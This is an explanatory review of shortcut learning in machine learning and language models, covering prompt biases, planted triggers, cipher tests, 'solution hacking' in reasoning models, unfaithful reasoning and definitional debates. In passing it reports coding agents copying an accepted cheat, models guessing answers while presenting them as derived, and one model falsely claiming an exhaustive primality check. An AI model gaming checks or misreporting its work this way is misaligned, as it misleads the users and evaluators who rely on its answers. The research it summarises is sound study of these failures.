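With four examples, calibration raised the small GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1 to 79.9 per cent. The version with 175 billion parameters started at 93.6 per cent and gained 0.7 points. GPT-3's largest gain, from 22.0 to 59.7 per cent, came when the large version sorted texts into the 14 topics without any examples, so examples could not have caused the bias in that test.

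Calibration removes a bias that is the same for every input. It should do little to reduce reliance on a cue that occurs only in some inputs, because the "N/A" input used to estimate the bias doesn't contain that cue.

### Whether sensitivity to option order is a shortcut

In multiple-choice tests, models often choose an option because of its position or letter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering the options changed accuracy by roughly 13 to 75 per cent. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and LLaMA models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers disagree about whether the letter or the position matters more, and step-by-step prompting doesn't remove the bias.

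A model's preference for answers in a certain position is usually not a shortcut in the 2020 sense, because a shortcut has to do well on data like the training data. If each of four positions holds the right answer equally often, always choosing the first option scores 25 per cent, no better than guessing. In the 2020 taxonomy, position would be an uninformative feature here, like the presence of white pixels in the stars-and-moons task.

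A preference for certain option positions becomes a shortcut if it helps the model choose the right answers in training. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a decision model called Laya, whose training program keeps the options in their original order by default. A note in the code warns that the model can learn a position preference as a result. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark in which several options can be right, suggests that general language models have learned such preferences from data with fixed orders. Shuffling its options lowered the scores of all three models tested, and Claude 3 Haiku's exact-match score fell by 24 points. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since shuffling can also disrupt a sensible order, such as numbers from low to high.

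Position may instead matter only as a tie-breaker. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the order of the choices matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three. A 2026 study by Tamba, which *Bits or permutations?* also describes, could detect position bias in four models only where their accuracy was roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The upper limit fits this explanation, because a model that is nearly always right should have few ties to break. The lower limit is harder to explain, because a model that is often wrong should have more ties. Strong current models may show no order effect on an easy benchmark and still have one on harder questions.

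Common-token bias fits the definition of a shortcut better than most order effects do, because common words are more often the right continuation in pretraining text. Preferring them helps on that text but fails on tasks where each label is correct equally often.

### Triggers planted in the examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, created acquired shortcuts on purpose. In a prompt with four labelled reviews, they added a trigger, either a common word or the neutral sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label, say "positive". They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label, so a model that followed the trigger would mislabel them.

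GPT2-large's accuracy fell from 63.5 to 22.0 per cent on one set of film reviews with the trigger word. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model was following the trigger rather than answering at random. The accuracy of OPT-13B, a stronger model, fell from 96.0 to 62.3 per cent on another set with the trigger sentence. Two controls support this reading. Prompts with triggers worked nearly as well as ordinary ones on unaltered reviews, and adding triggers to the test reviews but not the prompts made little difference.

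A trigger in one of eight examples hurt performance more than a trigger in half of them. Searching for better examples did not help, but adding more examples generally made the drop smaller. Shakespearean English also worked as a trigger, and real examples are more likely to share a style than to share an odd sentence.

The prompt gives the model two rules, but the labels "positive" and "negative" indicate which one the user wants, and a person would ignore the trigger. The case is most similar to the stars and moons example, except that the user can remove the shortcut opportunity by changing a few lines of text.

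### Common and rare ciphers

In a shift cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences for each of the 25 possible shifts. Each prompt stated the shift and included one solved example.

GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences in a shift cipher when each letter had been moved 1, 3 or 13 places along the alphabet, but fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. Its accuracy was 82 per cent with a shift of 1, 2 per cent with a shift of 2 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. Complexity cannot explain the result, since counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three. Spelling was not the problem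 either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly.

GPT-4's accuracy did not always follow frequency. It did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the web text that the researchers examined. They suggest that its training data may have had a different mix of documents. A comparison of sorting tasks supports the general explanation. GPT-4 sorted words alphabetically with 80 per cent accuracy and in reverse with 32 per cent, and alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse order. With numbers, where the two orders are about equally common, it scored 82 and 80 per cent.

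The likelihood of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, accuracy fell from 51 per cent for likely sentences to 13 per cent for unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one sentence fits a coded message, so P(input | output) should be zero for all others, and P(output), the probability of the sentence as English, should not matter. But if the model estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, several sentences remain possible, and the model tends to favor the one that is most probable as English. For example, GPT-4 decoded a message saying that something was "not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

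Song and colleagues class this as domain-label bias. It resembles a shortcut because the model succeeds on the shift that was common in training and fails on others, where the intended rule of counting back through the alphabet would still work. A memorised table of letters for a shift of 13 would produce this pattern, and it would not be overfitting, because it would decode new messages with that shift. However, the experiment does not show which rule GPT-4 used, and the model may have had too little practice with the rare shifts.

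McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for these models, not that the models cannot do them. Later work supports this. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a message whose letters were shifted by 6 after writing out each letter, but got an encoding task wrong when it answered immediately. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the alphabet.

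In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It decoded likely sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but it decoded less likely sentences better with the more common shift of 13. Its overall accuracy still rose with the likelihood of the answer, from 47 to 92 per cent. It scored 100 per cent when making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters, but it used far more reasoning for the second letters. Near-perfect scores can therefore hide a difference in difficulty, and this may also be true of newer models.

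### Shortcut Suite

The cipher and trigger tests use unusual tasks or inputs. In Shortcut Suite, Yuan and colleagues return to natural language inference and test six cues with different kinds of prompt. Three of the cues come from HANS. For the other three, they alter MultiNLI examples by adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, repeating phrases such as "red is red" five times, or rewriting the premise in biblical English.

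With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 85.6 per cent on ordinary MultiNLI items. Its score fell to 54.3 per cent with the added negation, 67.4 with the repetition and 70.0 with biblical English. It also answered "contradiction" more often when there was a negation, as it would if it relied on the word "not". But some errors may be defensible, because a premise about a hotel does not mention whether green is red, and a strict reader might therefore call the longer hypothesis neutral.

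Adding solved examples to the prompt sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 got 83.8 per cent of the non-entailed word-overlap pairs right without examples and 38.7 per cent with three random MultiNLI examples. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs rose from 69.5 to 93.3 per cent, so the examples mainly made it answer "entailment" more often. When the examples came from the shortcut tests, it got 90.3 per cent of the non-entailed pairs right. Yuan and colleagues write that examples from these tests still give lower accuracy than no examples, but in their results this is true only for the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs.

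Examples can also correct a model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked reasoning models to predict students' grades from data that included misleading features. Without examples, longer reasoning worsened the predictions of all the Claude models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Adding solved examples made every model more accurate, however long it reasoned. Examples had the opposite effect in Vaid's experiments, where many 2026 coding agents copied a cheat after seeing one accepted, though Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Recent models thus still take rules from their context, whether or not those rules help.

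### Whether larger models rely on shortcuts more

Du and colleagues report that larger fine-tuned models are more robust, while Song and colleagues write that larger language models are more prone to both instinctive and acquired shortcuts. Both can be right about the studies they cite, because a larger model is usually better at learning from whatever it receives. It can learn the exceptions to a shortcut from fine-tuning data, but a prompt with a planted trigger may give it little to learn except the shortcut.

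Tang and colleagues' smallest model, GPT2-base, illustrates the second case. It lost only 0.2 points on one set of film reviews with the word trigger, but it had scored only 50.2 per cent without it. A model that has learned nothing from the prompt cannot lose much when the prompt is misleading. Song and colleagues cite a similar explanation, that larger models, unlike smaller ones, can learn new links between inputs and labels from examples.

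The trend is less consistent among the OPT models, which all did much better than chance on the reviews. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The first three rows use the sentence trigger, and the last uses a word trigger in a task where the model must find a film director's name.

| Task | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 33.7 |
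| Film reviews (MR) | 17.5 | 17.4 | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 49.8 | 58.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| Director's name | 15.6 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Of the models tested, the largest lost the most performance on the film reviews and the least on the other two tasks. Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to shortcuts in both classification and extraction. The OPT results for extraction mostly contradict this.

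The type of prompt also matters. The next table shows Yuan and colleagues' results for LLaMA 2, averaged over the non-entailed pairs from the three HANS tests.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 37.3 | 16.3 | 43.1 |
| Three examples | 56.0 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| No examples, step by step | 40.7 | 57.7 | 46.6 |
| Examples, step by step | 38.2 | 40.3 | 52.9 |

Accuracy falls steadily with size only when the prompt contains examples and the model answers directly. In that setting, the 70B model labelled nearly every HANS pair "entailment". The cause was probably the overlap between the paired sentences rather than a general preference for that label, because the model scored 57.8 per cent on ordinary MultiNLI examples, where a constant answer would score about 33. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA 3's average accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent for the 8B model to 49.3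 for the 70B model, but step-by-step prompting raised both and narrowed the gap to four points.

Du and colleagues also report that GPT-3 had a smaller gap between MultiNLI and HANS than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, though it still did much better where the shortcuts gave the right answer. This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because GPT-3 had also not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Another study in their survey varied the fine-tuning while keeping the model the same size. RoBERTa-large resisted the overlap shortcut fairly well when prompted without task training, but relied on it more as researchers fine-tuned it on more labelled examples. Much of GPT-3's advantage may therefore have come from not being fine-tuned on the biased data.

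Comparisons between the strongest models cannot settle how size affects reliance on shortcuts, since companies rarely publish the models' sizes. GPT-4 did best overall in Shortcut Suite, but it also differed from the others in its data and training. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) therefore tested only open models, all of which process both images and text. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in a minority of comparisons. Across 375 such cases, step-by-step prompting removed the typical disadvantage, but the larger model still did clearly worse in about a quarter of them.

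## Correct answers reached without the intended reasoning

A language model that works step by step produces a written solution as well as an answer, and either can be sound when the other is not. Some researchers now use the term "shortcut" for correct answers that a model reaches without using the ability the problem was meant to test, as well as for failures such as Song and colleagues' reasoning-label bias.

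This usage drops the 2020 requirement that a shortcut fail on out-of-distribution data. A model that solves quadratic equations by trying out numbers might never fail on them, but in the newer sense it still takes a shortcut if the test is meant to check whether the model can derive the roots. The newer sense also applies to a single written solution, while the 2020 definition covers a rule that a model applies to many inputs.

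Shortcuts of this kind do not show up in ordinary scores. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most mathematics benchmarks still score only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer supported by a proof.

### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, published in August, call the problem solution hacking. They cite the 2020 paper as a broader account of models that rely on unintended strategies. By their definition, a solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the targeted ability with a strategy that experts would not accept for that problem. They apply three criteria:

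1. The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is designed to test. Guessing an incidental value does not count.
2. The strategy avoids the targeted ability. A valid method that differs from the reference solution is not a hack.
3. The reasoning does not establish the answer independently. It shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions.

Testing a candidate answer can be a hack in one solution and acceptable in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed the percentage and stopped, without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87 per cent) or the nitrate (77 per cent). This was a hack because the model had not ruled out the other salts. In a similar problem, a model's use of the technique was acceptable because it first derived an equation linking the masses, then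 tried iron and used the equation to exclude the other candidates.

In other hacks, the model generalises from a few cases. One problem asked for the longest closed tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula as if it were well known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to 1,038.

### Six consecutive primes

The main example that Ren and colleagues give is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model solved it as follows:

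1. It took the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162.3.
2. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 to see which were prime.
3. It multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave N.

Ren and colleagues write that this meets all three criteria because a local search replaced the intended number-theoretic derivation and showed only that the primes matched the given product. They do not say what that derivation was.

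Matching the product is enough, however, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The search range is also justified. The six primes cannot all be larger or all be smaller than the sixth root of N, so the root must lie between the smallest and the largest. Only five runs of six consecutive primes contain a given point between two primes, so there are at most five products to check. If the primality tests were sound, the solution establishes its answer and does not meet the third criterion.

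The example raises a wider objection, that numerical search is a legitimate part of mathematics. A famous result from 2026 supports this. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, and the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that a map can be reversed if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprints. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to

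(u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1), (½, −3, 26) and (−½, 3, 26) all map to (−1, 0, 0), so the result doesn't show where a point started. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the counterexample fits into one social media post. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, regardless of how the model found it.

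The definition of solution hacking allows for this objection. Ren and colleagues exempt candidate testing if it is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive. This exempts the Jacobian counterexample but not the thallium and tour solutions, whose checks left other answers open. The check on the six primes is conclusive, so whether that solution is a hack depends entirely on what the problem's author wanted. Geirhos and colleagues had the same difficulty with the intended solution, but in their scheme a failure on new data is at least separate evidence that something is wrong.

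### How often models do it

Ren and colleagues asked experts with doctorates to judge whether 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were hacks. The solutions came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts, one per solution, called 35.2 per cent of them hacks, with the highest rate in mathematics (45.9 per cent) and the lowest in physics (26.5 per cent). These rates do not show how common hacks are in general, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an automatic check had flagged.

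They used the labels to build an automatic judge, in which the same three models vote but none votes on its own solutions. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 75.4 per cent of the solutions, compared with 65 per cent if every solution had been called clean. The judge found 61.2 per cent of the hacks the experts had identified, but it also wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions.

Some hacks are hard to detect without redoing the work. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

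The judge's error rates alone do not prove that all the rates reported by Ren and colleagues are lower bounds. Ren and colleagues describe them that way because the judge missed 40 hacks and raised only 32 false alarms. With the same error rates, however, the judge would overcount whenever fewer than about 30 per cent of the solutions were really hacks, and it reported lower rates than that for most of the stronger models. The final judge may well still undercount, as the early version seems to have done: a correction for the skewed sample raised that version's estimates, for example from 31 to about 37 per cent in mathematics.

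The judge flagged 2.2 per cent of solutions to common textbook problems, 28.3 per cent of those to competition problems and 37.4 per cent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a right one. The mix of models also differed between tests, because weaker models were tested only on the two harder sets. With only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates were 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 per cent, still a large increase.

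The next table covers only the harder problems and shows how much of each model's score came from hacks, in per cent.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers that were hacks | Correct and not hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
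| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more correct answers without hacks. This second ranking is uncertain because the gaps are small and the judge disagreed with the experts on a quarter of the solutions.

Hacking has generally become less common in newer models. In a separate comparison of successive versions, the rate fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent for GPT and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent for Gemini. The rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent by version 4.7, then rose to 35.2 per cent in version 4.8. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also found that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models. An earlier study it cites put this gap at about 16 percentage points.

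### Telling models not to guess

Ren and colleagues then tried to prevent hacks with instructions. Under the strictest one, the model had to name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed. If any key step was a guess, the model had to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

On a set of hard mathematics problems, this cut accuracy from 50.6 to 37.3 per cent, and the models declined to answer 27.3 per cent of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and not hacked fell less, from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent, so hacked answers accounted for 7.3 of the 13.3 points lost. The paper's detailed results for mathematics show smaller drops, from 52.8 to 44.0 per cent in accuracy and from 41.8 to 40.6 per cent in the share correct and not hacked.

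Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they guessed, forbidding guessing should have raised unhacked accuracy. In some cases it did. On competition mathematics, unhacked accuracy rose from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent when the models were told to prove that their answer was the only possible one. On the hard mathematics set, it rose from 41.8 to 44.6 per cent with a milder instruction that allowed search where the problem called for it. A model that used a hack may therefore still have been able to derive the answer.

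The strictest instruction also discouraged sound solutions. In physics, where few correct answers had been hacks, it lowered the share of questions answered correctly without a hack from 26.7 to 20.9 per cent.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, much as a faulty reward leads to reward hacking by agents. A guess sometimes earns the reward, but giving up never does. They did not test this explanation.

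### Skipped steps inside a model

A model can also skip steps without leaving any sign in its written solution. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes two kinds of shortcut that models take when they answer questions without writing out the steps.

A factual shortcut links the start of a question directly to the answer. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands should identify France and then its capital. It could also answer "Paris" because the tower and the city often occur together. The same shortcut would give the wrong answer for the Taj Mahal, which is in Agra, not in India's capital. One study in the survey decoded models' internal activity and found a representation of the intermediate item, such as France, when the model reasoned through it, but not when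 it took the direct route. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the direct shortcuts.

Structural shortcuts rely on regularities in a problem's form. In another study, models doing arithmetic treated the order of the numbers as irrelevant, which is right for addition but not for subtraction. They did well on problems with a fixed layout and failed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

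Both kinds fit the 2020 definition because they fail when the regularity no longer holds. Pan and colleagues conclude from the threefold drop that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. This is too strong as a general claim, because the models still answered some of the questions without shortcuts, and the survey also describes training that replaced guessing with a step-by-step search for the intermediate facts.

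Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how a model comes to skip a step that it has written down. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic in which results wrap around at 97. A typical example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

since −1 becomes 96. To see where the answer comes from, the researchers changed the middle step. If 18 becomes 30, a model that works stepwise should answer 11, because 30 − 19 = 11. A model that skips the step still answers 96, which it has calculated directly from the original problem.

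In error-free training data, using the middle step and solving the original problem both always give the right answer, but the models learned to use the middle step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because computing 18 − 19 takes one operation and solving the original problem takes two. The simpler rule was the intended one here, unlike in the digits-and-photographs experiment.

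The researchers then put random errors into the training data. The models kept relying on the middle step when it contained few errors, but quickly switched to skipping it above a certain error rate. With errors in 1 per cent of the problems and 10 per cent of the middle steps, a model first worked stepwise, then became uncertain whenever the problem and the middle step disagreed, and finally ignored the middle step. This was sensible, since the original problem was now more reliable than the middle step. When problems took three operations instead of two, the models tolerated more errors before they switched.

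Another of their experiments, on planted shortcuts, is harder to interpret because it includes problems that end in multiplication by zero. The answer to these problems is zero whatever the middle step is, so an answer that stays the same when that step is changed does not show that the model skipped it. The whole study also used tiny models and no reinforcement learning, so it shows how skipping can arise but not how often it does in large systems.

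### Models trained with leaked answers

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the failure test that Ren and colleagues dropped. It counts a solution as shortcut reasoning if the model gets the right answer with a hint and a wrong one without it.

The researchers used three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave an explicit hint that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In another, they hid the correct answer in the training problems as the question number and trained the models by reinforcement learning until the models earned more reward than those trained without hints. Qwen2.5-3B, the model whose results they plot, then failed when the hint was missing or misleading.

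In one of their examples, each of 93 students takes mathematics, a foreign language or both. Seventy take mathematics and 54 take a language, so 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 take both and 39 take only mathematics. Without the hint, the hint-trained model worked this out correctly and repeated the answer several times. It then changed its answer to 28. Its stated reason was that 28 fitted "the options typically provided in such problems", although the problem had no options.

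Zhang and colleagues say such a model has lost its ability to reason. In this example, however, the model could still do the calculation but did not use the result. The training may therefore have changed how it chose an answer more than what it could work out.

The solutions often looked sound, so Zhang and colleagues tried to detect shortcuts from the model's confidence. They interrupted the model after each step, made it answer at once, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were on a few possible answers. Models that relied on a hint tended to settle on an answer early. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with hidden hints, this method detected shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o reading the written solutions. The method might miss a search like the one for the six primes, where the model does not have the answer until near the end.

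Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, also define shortcuts as methods that fail when the problem is changed. In one of their small artificial tasks, a model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but most of the training labels follow a simpler rule, whether the first number is at least 5. The two rules give different answers for 6 and 2, which add up to only 8 although the first number is above 5. If a method always gives the right answer, no example can distinguish it from the intended method by the answer alone, which is why Ren and colleagues needed experts to read the solutions.

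### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker avoids much of this difficulty because it requires a derivation, not just an answer. In Lean, the best-known system for mathematics, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A model can guess while searching for a proof, but the finished proof has to establish the theorem.

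AI systems met this standard on major open problems in 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) describes a disproof that OpenAI released on 24 November. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which extend polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to get from one corner to any other never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides. Kalai had organised an open online collaboration in 2010 that did not solve the problem. On the same day as the disproof, OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, on which Kalai had run a second collaboration in 2015 and 2016.

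The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because it came with a Lean certificate, without reading the argument. Huiberts notes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. A guess of "false" would have earned full marks on a test that scored only the answer, but it would have been useless as a proof. A single example would not have been enough either, because some polynomial is always large enough to cover one polytope. The disproof needed an infinite family of polytopes and an argument that covered all of them. According to Huiberts, the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so no program could have built it and counted its edges.

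*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* quotes an older study that attributed models' occasional right answers on Olympiad problems to pattern recognition or heuristic shortcuts. That explanation cannot account for a complete, machine-checked proof of a previously unproved result, but a model that can produce such a proof may still guess when only the final answer counts. The models also differ, since *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's results up to early October, attributes them to an unreleased internal model, whereas Ren and colleagues tested publicly available ones.

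Proof checkers allow a different shortcut because they do not check whether the formal theorem matches the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another is so weak that it can be proved by choosing the same point twice. A model that proved the weak version would pass the check without proving the intended theorem.

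Formal statements that don't match the original mathematics have affected benchmarks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal problems that were much easier than the originals, yet a model still received full credit for solving them. The risk grows when AI systems translate mathematics in bulk. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses Meta's translation of 26 textbooks into Lean, in which experts soon found mistakes even though Lean had accepted all 45,000 declarations. For a single famous conjecture, specialists only have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original, because Lean checks the proof.

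## Competing definitions of a shortcut

Specialists can compare a formal theorem with the intended one because somebody can write the intended one down, but few other tasks allow this. Geirhos and colleagues place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder" and concede that it is mostly impossible to formalise for complex problems. This is also why people use machine learning for such problems. Anyone who could state exactly what makes something a cow could program the rule without training examples. But it means that the definition of a shortcut depends on something nobody can fully specify.

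Later authors tried to define shortcut learning through things they could find in the data or list in advance. Their definitions agree on the standard examples but differ on the harder ones.

### An attribute that occurs with several labels

Ye and colleagues define spurious correlations using a training set in which each example has a label y and an attribute a, such as the background of a photograph. The pair ⟨y, a⟩ is a spurious correlation if a is "non-predictive" of y and also occurs with other labels. The label and attribute together define the example's group, g = (y, a).

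In Waterbirds, the label y is waterbird or landbird and the background a is water or land, which gives four groups. Water backgrounds occur with both kinds of bird, so ⟨waterbird, water⟩ meets the definition.

The word "non-predictive" is misleading, because the background in Waterbirds predicts the label very well, and an attribute that predicted nothing would not be correlated with the label. Ye and colleagues probably mean that the attribute does not fully determine the label. Even so, the definition covers only data in which the correlation has exceptions. By this definition, the stars-and-moons training images contained no spurious correlation, because each location appeared with only one shape, yet the network used location as a shortcut.

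### Relevant features and where the correlation comes from

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey from a group based largely in Darmstadt, starts from the task instead. A task maps a set of input features, F_input, to a set of target features, F_target. Some of the input features, F_relevant, are the ones a model needs to solve the task in the intended way. A function c gives the strength of the correlation between two features, from 0 to 1. The correlation c(fᵢ, fⱼ) is spurious if

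fᵢ ∉ F_relevant and fⱼ ∈ F_target.

The strength of the correlation makes no difference, so location in the stars-and-moons images counts as spurious even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The survey calls a correlation world-induced if it exists in nature, and so in the true distribution P_gt. It calls a correlation sampling-induced if it arises because people collect data from P, a distorted version of P_gt. Some sampling-induced correlations are deliberate, including those from poisoned training data, watermarks and datasets built to test for shortcuts.

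By that last criterion, Waterbirds belongs in both categories. The link between waterbirds and water is real, but the dataset's creators chose how strong to make it. The division has no obvious place for a real correlation that a dataset exaggerates, though such cases may be common. Better sampling would remove the exaggeration but leave the real correlation.

A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Ye and colleagues also reserve "shortcut" for correlations that models learn, so both surveys keep the 2020 paper's distinction between a correlation in the data that a model could use and a decision rule that uses it. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, had used the word for the correlation itself.

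The choice of F_relevant still depends on what whoever applies the definition wants, though they must list the relevant features explicitly. The Darmstadt survey acknowledges this dependence, noting that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious.

The survey's definition also drops both of the tests in the 2020 definition. Under it, a detector that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube takes a shortcut even if the tube works as a cue in every hospital. Amazon's hiring tool took one when it marked down the word "women's", whether or not its ratings were otherwise good. The definition also has difficulty counting the cat in elephant skin as a case of shortcut learning. Skin texture is surely relevant to recognising an elephant, so a network that relies only on texture is using a relevant feature badly, not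 an irrelevant one. One could reply that the relevant feature is texture in combination with shape. But nobody can write down the intended solution, and a list that specified how to combine its features would come close to doing so.

### What the surveys object to in earlier work

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises Ye and colleagues for tying the definition to group robustness, the line of research that produced worst-group accuracy. Its main objection is that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and the stars and moons example supports this. Ye and colleagues' 2024 text predates the criticism, so it contains no reply. Their survey has since appeared in a journal as *The Clever Hans Mirage* by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), with 19 authors instead of five.

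The Darmstadt survey's objection to Geirhos and colleagues is weaker. The survey builds on their description but calls it insufficient for relating shortcuts to spurious correlations and confounders. It paraphrases their definition of a shortcut as "an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data". This paraphrase leaves out the i.i.d. and o.o.d. tests, without which overfitting would count as a shortcut.

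Many machine learning papers use "confounder" as another name for a shortcut feature. In causal research, a confounder is a common cause of two things, and the survey recommends keeping the word for this meaning. If a bird's build determines both where it lives and whether people call it a waterbird, then its build is the confounder and the background is only correlated with the label. The survey adds that a shortcut does not need a confounder, because a model can also predict a cause from its effect. For example, a model can predict a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it.

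A table in the survey compares earlier surveys by whether they cover the definition, origin, detection and mitigation of shortcuts. It lists the 2020 paper as covering only the first two. But that paper has a section headed "Detecting shortcuts", which sets out three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test, and a box with eight examples of such tests. The table is therefore wrong about detection, unless it counts only catalogues of methods.

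The cross for mitigation is easier to defend. The 2020 paper has a section on research that might overcome shortcut learning, with six headings that include fairness and meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly to new conditions). But most of the headings get only one paragraph, and Geirhos and colleagues say an exhaustive list is out of scope. The same table does not credit Ho and colleagues with a definition, although they give one, and it omits the survey by Du and colleagues.

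### Four reasons for objecting to a correlation

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one between two variables that have no causal link. Bell and Wang (2026) found in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that machine learning researchers rarely use the term this way.

They searched an academic database for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and found 713. From a random 200 they kept 49 relevant ones, added 16 from bibliographies, and used these 65 to work out their categories. They then went through the other 513 with an assistant and kept 222, for a total of 287. They call each category a pragmatic frame, meaning a practical reason for objecting to a correlation. One paper can have several, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100 per cent. The last column applies each reason to a pneumonia model that relies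 on the hospital's metal token.

| Reason | A model should use correlations that… | Papers | Share | Fault of the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% | It fails at new hospitals |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | 36% | The token is not part of the lungs |
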